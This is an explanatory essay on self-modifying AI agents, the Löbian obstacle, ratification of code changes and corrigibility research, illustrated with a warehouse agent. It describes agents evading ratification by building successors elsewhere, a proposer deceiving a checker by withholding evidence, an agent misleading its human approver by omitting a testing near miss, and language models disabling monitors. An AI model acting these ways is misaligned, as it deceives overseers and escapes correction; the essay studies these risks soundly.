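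### An untrusted proposer and a trusted checker

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper includes a design of this kind, which splits an agent into an untrusted part that proposes actions with proofs and a trusted part that verifies the proofs. The verifier rejects bad proofs, so even a careless or hostile proposer can't use one to get an unsafe action approved. At worst, the proposer withholds a good proof, and the agent does nothing.

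Fallenstein and Soares describe agents with the same structure, which follow a default policy when no valid proof arrives. They connect this design to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's aim of building an artificial general intelligence that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". A default of doing nothing is at least unlikely to destroy the world. The part that makes suggestions then only has to be probably beneficial, so its designers can choose it for its ability even if they don't fully trust it.

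The proposer can also be a human. An engineer at the warehouse could write a planner by hand and submit it with a proof. The checker would treat it like a planner the agent had written, so a tired or bribed engineer could do no more damage than a faulty program. The designers wouldn't need a logical theory of how the engineer thinks. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which the machine proposes and a human approves.

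This split makes the self-trust problem smaller, because a successor can have an entirely new proposer without anyone having to trust it. The problem remains for the checker, because the old checker has to approve any new one, and the obstacle returns if both rely on the same theory. The proposer also still chooses among the plans that pass. If the checker tests only the clause about people, a proposer could put one customer's orders last every evening, and every proof would be valid.

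The 2013 paper warns that the split between proposer and checker depends on logic being monotonic, which means that adding premises never makes a valid proof invalid. If a checker has proved from true premises that a plan is safe, nothing the proposer left out can make the plan unsafe. Probabilistic reasoning isn't monotonic, because new evidence can lower the expected utility of an action that used to look good.

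Suppose the checker accepts any plan with an expected profit of at least $20, and as far as it knows, the truck is equally likely to come to the north door or the south door. The proposer submits a plan to stack the parcels at the north door, which earns $50 if the truck comes there and $10 if it doesn't. The expected profit is $30, so the checker accepts. But the proposer has seen a message that the truck will come to the south door and has left it out. With the message, the expected profit would have been $10, and the checker would have refused. An untrusted proposer can therefore do harm by choosing what to reveal, even when everything it submits is true and the checker calculates correctly.

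Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoid this problem by requiring the agent to observe every uncertain quantity before it acts. The proposer then has nothing to hide, but the agent can't assign a probability to anything in advance. If it recorded a probability of 0.7 for an event and changed this to 1 after seeing it happen, its logic would contain the contradiction 0.7 = 1. Having to observe everything first also removes most of the benefit of reasoning with probabilities.

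The design by Fallenstein and Soares suggests a less drastic solution. They start from a fixed function, EU(o, a), which gives the expected utility of an action a after an observation o. The proposer receives the same observation as the rest of the agent. It must prove that

*EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, default action for o).*

The evidence is part of the statement to be proved, so a proposer with no other source of information has nothing to leave out. The agent never has to calculate the function's values, because its proofs can use the function's definition alone. However, the function has to contain essentially everything the agent believes about its environment, and the designers have to trust it completely. If the proposer has a private source of information, as in the truck example, the proof will still be valid, but the action it supports may be a poor one.

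### Letting the second agent think but not act

In Weaver's simpler alternative to successors that act, the second agent only proves theorems. Delegation then becomes the question of whether M may rely on what M′ has proved, and his box rule already allows this.

The equivalent for a machine that modifies itself is a limit on which code it may rewrite. The warehouse agent might be free to change how it looks for plans and proofs, but not the code that decides which theorems permit an action or the code that moves the robots. The fixed code's reliance on theorems from the rewritten code would still need a justification, which could be a proof that the rewritten code reports a theorem only after the theorem's proof has passed a fixed check. PA can prove such facts about programs without its own soundness schema.

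Restricting the code avoids the need for Weaver's nonstandard numbers, but the parts that control action can then never improve. If the fixed code is slow, or one of its axioms about the warehouse is wrong, the agent can work out a better version but can't install it. The designers also have to identify correctly which code leads to action. For example, a planning routine that can write files could affect the robots through a program that isn't on the list.

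### A fixed meta level

A commenter on a post in which Demski described his research on tiling argued more broadly for leaving part of a system fixed. The commenter agreed that the Löbian obstacle matters for systems that improve themselves all the way to superintelligence, but thought that it makes the research much harder. The commenter suggested instead assuming a fixed meta level, where the learning algorithm stays the same while the system it trains could become very powerful. This might make it easier to prove, or at least to argue informally, that the system will end up with the properties its designers want. The commenter had in mind systems capable enough for one decisive task that makes the world safer, and saw current deep learning as already having this general form.

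In deep learning, a fixed program adjusts the numbers that determine what a neural network does. The program never has to approve its own replacement, so Löb's theorem causes no difficulty. In the terms used for the warehouse, changes are allowed to the network but not to the training program. People can still rewrite the program between training runs, and they decide whether to trust the new version.

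Demski replied that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic tiling results seem strong enough and rely on less suspicious solutions. He also preferred proving safety properties of a whole system, and showing that they tile, to proving a safety statement for every action. This is also a criticism of act-by-act ratification, since a checker that examines each plan separately may miss harm that results only from many plans together. Demski did not dismiss a limited system built for one task, but he was more optimistic about safety criteria and designs that researchers could agree on and that might reach commercial AI, perhaps through regulation.

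The two also disagreed about what a fixed learning algorithm guarantees. Demski pointed out that if we don't know what algorithm the trained system has learned, we can't rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement. Knowing what the system would eventually settle into isn't enough, because interesting learning systems would take too long to get there. The commenter answered that good enough guarantees about the system would imply that any such agents were too limited and well contained to improve themselves, but doubted that people could work out how to train systems with such guarantees within two decades.

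The answer seems right but incomplete, because it makes the case for a fixed meta level depend on guarantees about what the system learns that nobody yet has. Demski's post gives another reason not to rely on a fixed level alone. If a system would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its designers are effectively working against it and have to make sure it never gets that chance. He therefore thinks it wise to build precautions that the system would choose to keep, even if nobody intends to let it modify itself.

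## Agents that build new agents outside the ratification rule

Even if a checker must approve every change to the warehouse agent's planner, the agent can still write a second program and start it on another machine. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff raise this objection in their 2013 paper. A rule that covers only an agent's changes to itself needs a boundary between the agent and the rest of the world, and a capable agent can use things outside any such boundary to change itself.

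Under Fallenstein and Soares's naturalistic principle, an agent judges a change to itself by the same standard as any other action. They build this into a model adapted from work by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring. In most older models, the agent is separate from its environment and only exchanges observations and actions with it. In their model, an action includes both outward behaviour, such as moving a robot's arm, and the state of the agent's program afterwards. Every action therefore determines which program will run next, and leaving the program unchanged is one choice among others. They add that a self-improving system may eventually want to spread over many computers, with no single part that plays the role of "the agent". Demski's project description, *seeking collaborators*, similarly defines the tiling problem as the question of when one agent will choose to modify another, and treats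 self-modification as the usual case.

### Where the agent ends

Suppose the warehouse agent buys a processor from a shop and connects it. The processor starts out as part of the outside world and is plainly part of the agent once it runs half of the agent's route planning, so a rule about self-modification has to specify when the change happens. If the purchase counts, many other purchases might count too. If only the connection counts, the agent could leave the processor in a separate computer, send it questions over the network and follow whatever answers come back. The agent's own code would not change, but most of the thinking behind its decisions would happen elsewhere. There are many intermediate arrangements between a calculator that the agent consults now and then and a second planner that it always obeys, with no obvious point at which the rule should start to apply.

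In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other hard case, the agent builds a device in the outside world that then rewrites the agent. The device could be a mechanical arm that opens the computer's case and swaps the disk. A rule based on what the agent itself does would not apply, because the agent has only built an arm. A rule based on effects would apply, but it would also have to cover every other action that might lead to a change in the agent's code. That class is very large and includes writing a report that persuades an engineer to install a different planner, and even producing a run of bad plans that leads the operators to upgrade the software.

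Fallenstein and Soares deal with part of this by allowing for the boundary to break down. Their agent weights the utility in that case by its probability, so it doesn't assume that its code will always control its behaviour. But this calculation can't determine whether a particular purchase needs approval.

### A separate criterion for changes to oneself

If someone could draw the boundary, the agent could use a different criterion on each side of it. Let A′ be a program that might replace the agent's own, and let b stand for any outward action, meaning one that doesn't change the agent's program. The split criterion then has two parts:

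- The agent takes an outward action b only if T ⊢ (b → G).
- The agent replaces its own program with A′ only if T ⊢ "for every b, if A′ does b, then □(b → G)", and T also proves that A′ follows this same split criterion.

Under the split criterion, the agent needs a proof that an outward action leads to the goal, but for a change to itself it needs only a proof that the new program will act on proofs. A1 could always prove this about A0 by reading A0's code, but it could not infer "b leads to G" from "T proves that b leads to G". The split criterion does not require that inference, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. A′ can approve its own replacement by the same reasoning, so the design tiles. Weaver's suggestion that an agent might act on a proof of provability is similar, but here it applies only to changes the agent makes to itself.

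People who believe that T is sound can see that every outward action in such a line of agents leads to G. The agent can't conclude this itself, so it may turn itself into A′ but may not build A′ on the computer next door, because building is an outward action and would need a proof that it leads to G. This is odd, since the same program might end up controlling the same robots in both cases. The procrastination paradox also remains, because the criterion doesn't require any agent to act. A line of agents that forever replace themselves with copies satisfies it.

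Yudkowsky and Herreshoff conclude that the Löbian obstacle comes from combining three principles, and that dropping any one removes it. Without the Vingean principle, the agent could check each of its successor's actions in advance. Without tiling, it could build successors that reason in weaker theories, as in the descending chain. Without the naturalistic principle, it could use the split criterion.

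External ratification of rule changes gives up the naturalistic principle, since changes to the agent go through a ratifier while the agent judges its other actions itself. A designer could keep the principle by sending every action through the ratifier and holding them all to one standard. But the ratifier would then have to approve starting a new planner on another machine. If the planner acts on PA proofs, a ratifier that reasons in PA can't prove that starting it is safe, so the self-trust problem returns.

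### Why a stricter standard for self-change may not last

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff think it is "likely to be futile in the long run" to demand more evidence for self-modification than for anything else an agent does, though this is many people's first instinct. Suppose the warehouse company accepts a one-in-a-thousand risk of a serious accident from an ordinary action but only a one-in-a-million risk from a change to the agent's code. Tests put the risk from the new planner at one in ten thousand, so the agent can't install it. But the agent can run the planner as a separate program on a spare computer, forward the day's orders to it and pass on the results. A program that never met the stricter standard then does all the planning, without any violation appearing in the log of approved changes.

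This can happen even if the agent has no wish to escape control. If it searches for the most efficient way to get the trucks loaded, and ratification is slow, plans that avoid ratification will tend to score well. A more capable agent finds more such plans, so the problem gets worse in the long run.

The argument that an agent may build new agents outside the ratification rule is based on incentives and is not a proof. Its strength depends on what the agent can do. An agent that can only choose routes from a printed list cannot build another agent. The argument seems strong for an agent that can write and run code, as many present systems can. Designers could respond in three ways: extend the rule to every agent the original builds, remove its ability to build agents, or give it a preference for keeping the rule.

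### Extending the rule to every new agent

The split criterion is easy to extend in theory. Its second part could apply whenever the agent starts a program A′ anywhere, not only when A′ replaces the agent. This would remove the odd asymmetry, because the agent could build a helper that reasons as it does. Because the second part covers only what A′ decides to do, the agent would also have to prove that the building work itself does no harm, for example that the new machine won't overload the circuit that powers the aisle sensors.

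The harder task is to define an agent. A script that reorders a queue is probably not one, and a trained neural network with control of the robots probably is. A contractor who follows the agent's written instructions is a person, but does much the same job for the warehouse as a program. A narrow definition would still let the agent build some new agents without ratification, but a broad one would send almost everything to the ratifier, including most purchases and emails.

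Even when everyone agrees that something is an agent, there may be no way to find out whether it is safe. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that no program can decide correctly, for every agent in every environment, whether the agent will ever do something catastrophic. For any program P, the proof builds an agent that does nothing unless P finishes, and then takes one catastrophic action. A program that could classify all such agents could also tell which programs eventually finish. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable.

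The result is less damaging to ratification than it sounds, because a ratifier can refuse agents it can't classify, and builders can write programs that are easy to check. Nayebi also argues that an efficient randomized check is possible if the verifier looks only at a limited number of steps, but an agent that misbehaves only after those steps would pass.

### Limiting the agent's means

Designers could instead deny the agent the means to build anything. They could remove its network access, its budget and its permission to start new processes, and keep the learning algorithm fixed, as in the proposal for a fixed meta level. They would then not need to limit how well the agent reasons, as long as its only output is a list of routes.

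This works only if the designers have thought of every way an output could become an agent. The previous section described a proposed planner whose plans were small programs for reacting to sensor readings. A complex enough plan of that kind is a new agent, and it would leave the system through the one approved channel.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, object to relying on restrictions for another reason. They expect that an agent smarter than its designers might get around limits the designers thought very solid, and they consider it unwise to build a system that would resist its creators if it could. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by installing a cooler to counteract the heater. The objection applies most strongly to an agent that already gains from building new agents outside the rule. If an agent has no such incentive, restrictions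 mainly guard against accidents, and they seem well worth having for that purpose.

### A preference for the rule, and barnacles

If an agent wanted its successors to stay under the ratification rule, no one would need to stop it from building agents outside the rule. Arbital's *Utility indifference* states this aim for an off switch. The AI should want the switch to keep existing and working as it does now, even if it can modify itself. It should also not want to cause or prevent anyone pressing the switch. The equivalent for ratification would be an agent that places each new program under the ratifier because it prefers to.

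Such a preference has to survive in the successor, and the criteria considered so far guarantee very little about what a successor wants. Suppose A′ pursues both clauses of the warehouse goal but also likes to keep the robots' batteries as full as possible. It picks the plan that is best for the batteries from among those with a valid proof that the orders go out on time and that no robot enters an occupied aisle. The original guarantee still holds, but the successor has an extra goal, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call a *barnacle*.

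Barnacles get through because many plans can meet G, and the proof requirement doesn't determine which of them the agent chooses. This applies to both the single criterion and the split one. An agent that maximizes some quantity would be more selective, since a barnacle that uses up resources lowers the total, but it would still have no reason to reject a barnacle that uses none.

A preference for full batteries is probably harmless for a while, but it could give A′ a reason to resist being switched off if the operators tend to leave switched-off robots off their chargers. The two clauses don't forbid such resistance. If each generation can add a preference like this, the tenth successor may want many things that the first agent did not. Each agent must therefore be required to pass on acceptance of correction.

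### What *Corrigibility* requires and proves

Soares and colleagues call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. They require a corrigible system to preserve its programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down even as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems, so it may create new agents only if they are corrigible too. To make this precise, they study a shutdown button and list five conditions on the agent's utility function. The fourth is that the function must give the agent an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands. The fifth is that the agent should otherwise maximize its normal utility function.

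In this model, the agent takes a first action a, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, then takes a second action. N is its normal utility function, and S is one that rewards shutting down safely. The obvious design uses N if nobody presses the button and S if somebody does. Unless the agent expects about the same utility either way, this design gives it a reason to interfere with the button. It will accept some loss to prevent the press if it expects less utility from shutdown, or to cause the press if it expects more.

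*Utility indifference*, a technique due to Stuart Armstrong, removes the difference with a compensation payment. If somebody presses the button, the agent gets S plus

*f(a) = E(N, given no press and a) − E(S, given a press and a),*

where E is the expected value. After any first action, the agent then expects the same utility whether or not the press comes. It shuts down when the button is pressed, since f(a) doesn't depend on its second action. Nor will it pay anything to change the probability of a press.

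The same payment destroys any incentive to pass shutdown behaviour on. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site. In the warehouse, the agent might be writing software for a new fleet of robots. A version that responds to the button takes slightly longer to write. The figures here are invented:

| | Fleet that stops | Fleet that can't be stopped |
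|---|---|---|
| N, if there is no press | 99 | 100 |
| S, if there is a press | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensation f | 99 − 0 = 99 | 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 |
| Total, if there is a press | 99 | 100 |

Under S, the unstoppable fleet is a disaster, but the compensation grows by exactly as much as S falls. The agent therefore expects 100 from the unstoppable fleet and 99 from the other, whatever the probability of a press. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, the agent ranks its first actions only by the expected value of N given no press. Any gain in N therefore makes it prefer the unstoppable option, regardless of the loss in S. They write that the design "fails entirely" to meet the fourth condition.

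This result applies to only one design, so a different utility function might still lead an agent to build successors that accept correction. Armstrong's own version of utility indifference avoids this failure, but it makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, for example by taking bad gambles.

The failure points to a conflict between the fourth condition and the fifth. Until the button is pressed, an agent that acts exactly like a maximizer of N won't give up any N to keep its successors stoppable, so a corrigible agent has to depart from maximizing N at some point. Soares and colleagues leave open how much N it should give up. They reject "at all costs" because an agent following that rule might use huge resources to verify repeatedly that it could still shut down.

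The same reasoning seems to apply to a ratifier. If designers compensate an agent for every refusal so that it is always indifferent to refusal, it won't give up anything to make a new program subject to the ratifier either.

### Later formal work on inheritance

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) claims to meet the fourth condition. Its agent is supposed to avoid building unstoppable sub-agents and to give its successors the same shutdown behaviour, because it has an incentive to protect the reward function that encodes this behaviour. This incentive follows from the agent's goal and isn't written into it separately. The claim depends on three formal conditions, a world favourable to the agent's efforts to avoid a penalty, and some physical precautions when people build the agent. The paper also warns that the list of conditions for corrigibility sometimes covers less than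 we would like.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) first gives the agent a free way to refuse any update, such as a shutdown or a new goal, so it has no reason to spend effort blocking updates by other means. The agent's reward for an action is its own prediction of how well that action would serve the original goal if it refused updates, plus a small bonus if it accepts them. It gets this reward as soon as it has chosen the action, and later rewards don't count. Its best choice is therefore to take the action it would have taken anyway and accept updates.

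To cover successors, Hudson also lets the agent refuse updates to its descendants, so it loses nothing by building ones that accept correction. The agent also incurs a penalty for any action that creates an agent without this property. The penalty is larger than the gap between the best and worst actions under the original goal, so no advantage of an unstoppable successor can outweigh it. Hudson proves that the resulting goal is *recursively corrigible*, meaning that it is corrigible and any agents it gives an incentive to create are recursively corrigible too.

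Hudson thus holds that the agent should accept any loss, however large. The theorem also states that performance does not suffer as long as nobody requests an update, but it measures performance by a goal that already includes the penalty. If an unstoppable fleet would have been twice as productive, the company still loses the extra productivity.

Hudson assumes a known set of actions that create agents of the wrong kind, so the agent doesn't waste resources on endless checks. This assumption brings back the boundary problem, because Hudson leaves a full definition of agent-creating actions to others. Hudson suggests that, in the short term, designers could approximate the set as actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal, but this would leave out buying a finished controller from a shop.

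Soares and colleagues had already considered and rejected a penalty for building agents without shutdown buttons, since it encourages the agent to look for something that falls just outside the penalty's definition. Hudson weakens this objection by removing one motive for the search, the wish to avoid updates. An unstoppable successor may still be attractive because it takes fewer resources or is faster, and then only the penalty discourages the agent from building one. In one of Hudson's experiments, instructions based on the transformation cut the rate at which language models disabled a monitor from 73 percent to 1 percent, but no agent in any of the experiments built another agent, so the results don't address this problem.

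*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) leaves the preservation of safety measures out of scope and requires that agents not try to prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances. An agent could meet that requirement and still, for reasons of speed, build a successor that ignores such requests.

Nayebi makes inheritance part of the definition of corrigibility. The agent has five separate utility functions, weighted to put deference to humans first and ordinary usefulness last. One of its possible actions is "spawn", which Nayebi defines as starting a new agent with the same values as its parent. The main theorem puts an upper limit on the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible, provided that the errors in what it has learned are small. The theorem assumes that new agents inherit the values and does not prove it. The agent can also "write",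 and a program that it writes to a file and somebody later runs would not have come from "spawn", so this assumption would not cover it. The agent waits for human approval before it acts, so protection against this depends on a human noticing that the file contains a new agent.

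## Human beings as ratifiers

When the warehouse agent submits its new planner to the manager, she can read the code, look at test results, ask an engineer and then sign, without proving that the planner is sound. A ratifier that reasons in PA has to refuse a planner that acts on PA proofs, but the manager can accept it because she believes that PA is sound. She also believes that her own judgement is good enough for decisions like this one, though she can't prove either belief.

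Paul Christiano, whose work on probabilities was an early attempt to get around the Löbian obstacle, thinks a capable AI could make such decisions in much the same way. If he is right, the self-trust problem needs no special solution, either within the agent or through outside ratification.

### Christiano's argument

In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Christiano asks how to build an agent that pursues a goal, is willing to modify itself, and very probably keeps the same goal afterwards. He doubts that this is an especially important problem for AI safety. His argument has five steps:

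1. Agent A shares our values, which a utility function U represents.
2. A estimates any empirical or mathematical quantity as well as we do.
3. The value of an outcome in which another agent, B, exists is one of these quantities. It is the expected value of U, given that outcome.
4. A therefore won't predictably overestimate or underestimate how good it would be for B to exist.
5. So A will give B's existence the right weight when it decides what to do.

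B could be a later version of A or a new design. Christiano concludes that researchers will probably solve the problem anyway on the way to human-level AI, and that if they don't, they could safely leave it to a human-level AI.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. The quantities that A must estimate well include the value of agents that reason as A does, or better. A's estimates are also held to a human standard, so if people would misjudge a planner cleverer than any they have seen, A could misjudge it too and still satisfy the assumption. Step 1 assumes that someone has already built an AI that shares our values.

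Christiano agrees that logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that enough calculation or proof would settle, raises open questions, including how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy and how the output of a reasoning process can count as evidence. He accepts that an agent's reasoning about itself might be a useful test case, but he expects these questions to need quite different techniques from rules that license an agent to create successors.

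He suggests that an agent treat its own judgements like those of a wise colleague, as evidence that it can overrule when it learns something new. If an agent learns that it gives Y a probability of 49 percent and that Y is true, it should start believing Y. The soundness schema is much more rigid, because it requires the agent to accept whatever it proves, regardless of what else it learns.

### How much confidence a change needs

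Before Christiano's post, Fallenstein had defended MIRI's research in an online discussion with a graduate student who worked on program verification. The student thought the Löbian obstacle was an odd place to start, because people predict their own behaviour without running into it and programmers routinely prove facts about programs even though no method can settle every case.

Fallenstein asked the student to imagine a whole-brain emulation of himself, a computer simulation that thinks as he does. The emulation wants to become superintelligent but keep his values, and it considers billions of mostly small changes to itself, checking them with careful but imperfect human reasoning. Fallenstein expected the emulation to end up broken or with very different values if it carried on this way. Otherwise, it would work out how much confidence each change needs, realise that ordinary reasoning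 can't provide it, and never make most of the changes. Formally verified proof was the only way Fallenstein knew to reach enough confidence for most of them.

The arithmetic supports Fallenstein if there are billions of changes. To keep the total risk below 1 percent over a billion independent changes, the risk from each would have to be below about one in a hundred billion. No amount of reading or testing could establish that a change is that safe. A human ratifier would also run out of time, since approving a billion changes at one per second, day and night, would take almost 32 years.

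The student thought the example missed the main disagreement. He agreed, with some hedging, that some form of reasoning closer to human thought than to formal logic probably avoids the obstacle and is safe enough for self-modification. His main objection was that MIRI had no concrete example of a system the obstacle would stop. Fallenstein answered that nobody can write down a general AI that acts in the real world, so researchers have to use toy models for now. Fallenstein also granted that ordinary human reasoning doesn't run into the obstacle, and claimed only that such reasoning can't reach the confidence that self-modification requires.

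Christiano rejects the number and thinks we should talk about tens of changes, even in the most extreme case. Ten improvements of 30 percent each make a system more than thirteen times as efficient, and by then it can redo the earlier design work better. If each change carries an independent one-in-a-thousand risk, the total risk from ten changes is only about 1 percent. Developers could also batch small changes, which he estimates would slow progress by less than a quarter. One commenter replied that a 30 percent improvement is a lot for machine learning, even for a major change to the software.

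The small changes inside a batch still carry risk, but Christiano argues that their failures are highly correlated, so treating the risks as independent exaggerates the danger. He also thinks the worst errors are rare, because ordinary bugs seldom leave a program working almost exactly as intended while changing what it optimizes and giving it a motive to hide the change. An earlier version of the system could also watch the new one at work.

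### Replies to Christiano

Some replies questioned whether an AI would become a good judge of successors before it started building them. A system that specialised in computer science and mathematics might do most AI design before it matched people at general reasoning, and could then improve itself without weighing the risks as we would want. One commenter called this a "competence gap", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Christiano answered that the gap that matters is between being able to design powerful AI and being able to design powerful AI that does what its designer wants. He found it hard to imagine a system that understood why it was so capable but couldn't work out why it was motivated to do the right things, even with people available to explain.

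A mistake in an AI's standards of reasoning could also become permanent. If the designers leave out some valid form of argument, the AI may regard that form as an error and build successors that reject it too. Christiano expects an effective reasoner to adopt whatever forms of argument lead to correct predictions, much as people developed logic to fit the facts. One commenter was only partly convinced, arguing that axioms in the usual kind of formal logic can't distinguish the ordinary whole numbers from nonstandard ones, so an AI that reasons only about such axioms might take the human concept of number for a confusion. The commenter then admitted that the AI might accept set theory because it is useful, and could define the whole numbers within it.

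Fallenstein replied in *Trustworthy automated philosophy?* and conceded a good deal. In Fallenstein's example, the first agent shares our values, reasons as well as we do about computers and the external world, and has a design clean enough for its makers to understand. It improves itself ten or twenty times, by about 30 percent each time. Each version keeps running alongside its successor, checks the successor's reasoning for mistakes or plans to deceive it, and can shut the successor down to correct any fault it finds. Fallenstein thought this had a good chance of producing a system 13 to 190 times as capable that still had our values. That system could then design a more reliable method for longer and more radical series of changes.

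Fallenstein still doubted that anyone could build the first agent and know that it would reason well about problems unlike those in its tests. An AI might prove fifty interesting theorems to the satisfaction of leading mathematicians and still go wrong when it had to revise its basic picture of the world. It is also impossible to run a hundred cases of runaway self-improvement and count how many end well. Fallenstein therefore wanted something close to formal proof wherever an error would be catastrophic. For example, an AI that writes a database system could choose its algorithms by informal judgement but should prove that the finished code meets its specification.

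Christiano saw no such special role for proof. He considered good reasoning in new situations part of making good predictions, and thought the usual techniques could handle a system that predicted well in some settings but badly in others. Their disagreement is therefore about how far a good record can be trusted beyond the cases that produced it. A human ratifier has to decide the same thing about a new planner.

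### Whether people escape the self-trust problem

Löb's theorem concerns formal theories, and the manager doesn't derive her beliefs from a fixed list of axioms, so the theorem doesn't stop her from relying on her own judgement. But that doesn't give her the justification that A1 lacked. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in a comment on Sebastian Oberhoff's essay *Incompleteness ex machina*, rejects the idea that Gödel's theorem limits machines but not people. He points out that mathematicians are no more certain than a machine would be about the unproven consistency of a formal theory. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* extends the point to all reasoning, arguing that no agent can justify its way of reasoning from unchanging first principles. The post links this to David Hume's problem of induction, in which any argument that past experience is a guide to the future already relies on past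 experience.

People act anyway. According to Christiano, they have no built-in axiom of self-trust, and trust themselves only as far as experience has justified it. The manager, for example, has approved software for years and seen how it turned out.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff remark in their 2013 paper that any way humans have of avoiding the difficulty should also work for machines. If a good record justifies the manager's self-trust, the agent could keep a record too and trust itself for the same reason. Being human therefore gives a ratifier no logical advantage. Christiano has acknowledged that no formal framework yet captures the thought "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality", so nobody can say exactly what the agent would have to copy.

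Human self-trust still has some evidence behind it. The company can compare the manager's approvals with later accidents, so it doesn't have to take her word for her own reliability. Fallenstein also gives a reason to trust people somewhat further beyond their track record than we would trust machines. Natural selection is much better than human engineers at producing robust systems, and people have coped reasonably well with many environments unlike those in which they evolved. This robustness may be a special result of selection that other intelligent systems don't share. But none of this evidence comes from people judging designs produced by systems that reason better than they do, so for that task self-trust remains largely an assumption.

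The manager's advantages are practical. She can walk into an aisle and see that the sensors have missed someone. She knows what the company would consider a disaster, even if nobody wrote it into the agent's goal. Her mistakes also have different causes from the agent's, so she may catch an error that the agent would repeat no matter how often it checked.

### Trust in both directions

Even a good judge can reach a bad verdict if the agent controls what she sees. Demski and colleagues apply their definition of trust, under which one party wouldn't prefer to modify the other, to four relations:

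- **AI to AI.** An agent leaves the safeguards of its later selves and successors in place.
- **Agent to agent.** Trust here is a general test of rationality, which a decision theory fails if it recommends switching to a different theory. Causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes, fails in Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects you to leave a second box, containing a thousand dollars, untouched. An agent that follows the theory takes both boxes, but before the prediction it would rather become an agent that takes one.
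- **Human to AI.** People have no reason to wish that the AI were different.
- **AI to human.** The AI is content to let people make their own decisions, even when they intend to modify it.

Trust between AIs helps preserve existing safeguards, but human ratification also needs people and AI to trust each other. When the manager approves a planner, she ratifies a rule and won't see each plan, so she needs good reason to leave the planner alone afterwards. The agent must also be content to leave the decision to her. An agent can't edit people as it can edit code, but it can change what they decide by choosing what to tell them.

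An agent that doesn't trust its ratifier's judgment has a reason to mislead that person. Suppose an agent values its old planner at 80, expects the new one to be worth 100, and thinks its manager's verdict carries no information about the new planner. If it gives her a full report, there is an even chance that she will approve the change, so it expects 90, the average of 100 and 80. If it leaves out a near miss during testing, she will certainly approve, so it expects 100. The agent gains by misleading her, even though it has nothing against her and believes the new planner is good.

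Now suppose the agent thinks the manager notices things that it can't. The agent expects the new planner to be worth 140 if she would approve it after a full report, and only 60 if she would refuse. Before she decides, the planner is still worth 100 on average, so the selective report is still worth 100. But the full report is now worth 110, the average of 140 and 80, because her refusal would stop the agent from installing a planner worth only 60.

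With these payoffs, the agent prefers to tell her everything only if it expects the planner to be worth less than 80 in cases where she would refuse. This reason for honesty weakens as the agent comes to know more than she does. Lasting trust would require an agent that accepts her decision even when it disagrees, which is what work on corrigibility aims to achieve.

### What happens when proposals multiply

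Human ratification also takes time, and AI can produce proposals much faster than people can examine them. The best evidence comes from ordinary software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main code.

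Developers' output rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month for each active developer. By the end, the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
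| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. People's capacity for careful review evidently didn't grow with demand. On these figures, the number of pull requests with a commented human review rose by about two thirds, while the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

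The usual measures of success barely reflected this. The share of pull requests that developers merged slipped from 91 to 85 percent, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. But the merge rate is a weak measure of quality when the review before merging has become more lenient. Reversals are better evidence because they happen after the merge, but they reveal only the harmful changes that somebody noticed and chose to undo. The study found no sudden drop in quality, but it can't rule out hidden defects or code that will be harder to maintain.

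Reviewers did not approve AI-written changes more readily than others. After adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests were about as likely to get a human review as others by the same developer in the same month. They also drew about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to the end. Review became thinner for all changes because there were so many more of them. Pull requests that people still commented on did not move faster. The slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the surge, 114 at the peak and 73 in 2026. The company kept up by letting more changes bypass human review.

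This evidence comes from one company, which had unlimited AI tools and a public target, and its programs weren't agents rewriting themselves. But something similar could happen in the warehouse. Under a rule that a human must approve every change, a silent approval would count as full compliance. If the manager starts to receive three times as many proposals, the record could show her signature on every one even though she had examined fewer of them closely. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the depth of review as well as for output, and deciding in advance which changes may go ahead without a human.

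Scientific journals face a similar problem. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that reviewers used to treat clear and thorough prose as a sign of clear and thorough work, and that AI has made such prose effortless to produce. He proposes that reviewers mostly ignore the writing, and predicts that AI will eventually both write and review the papers. His warning about prose also applies to any ratifier who reads an agent's own account of its proposal, since a well-written explanation of the new planner is no evidence that the planner is safe.

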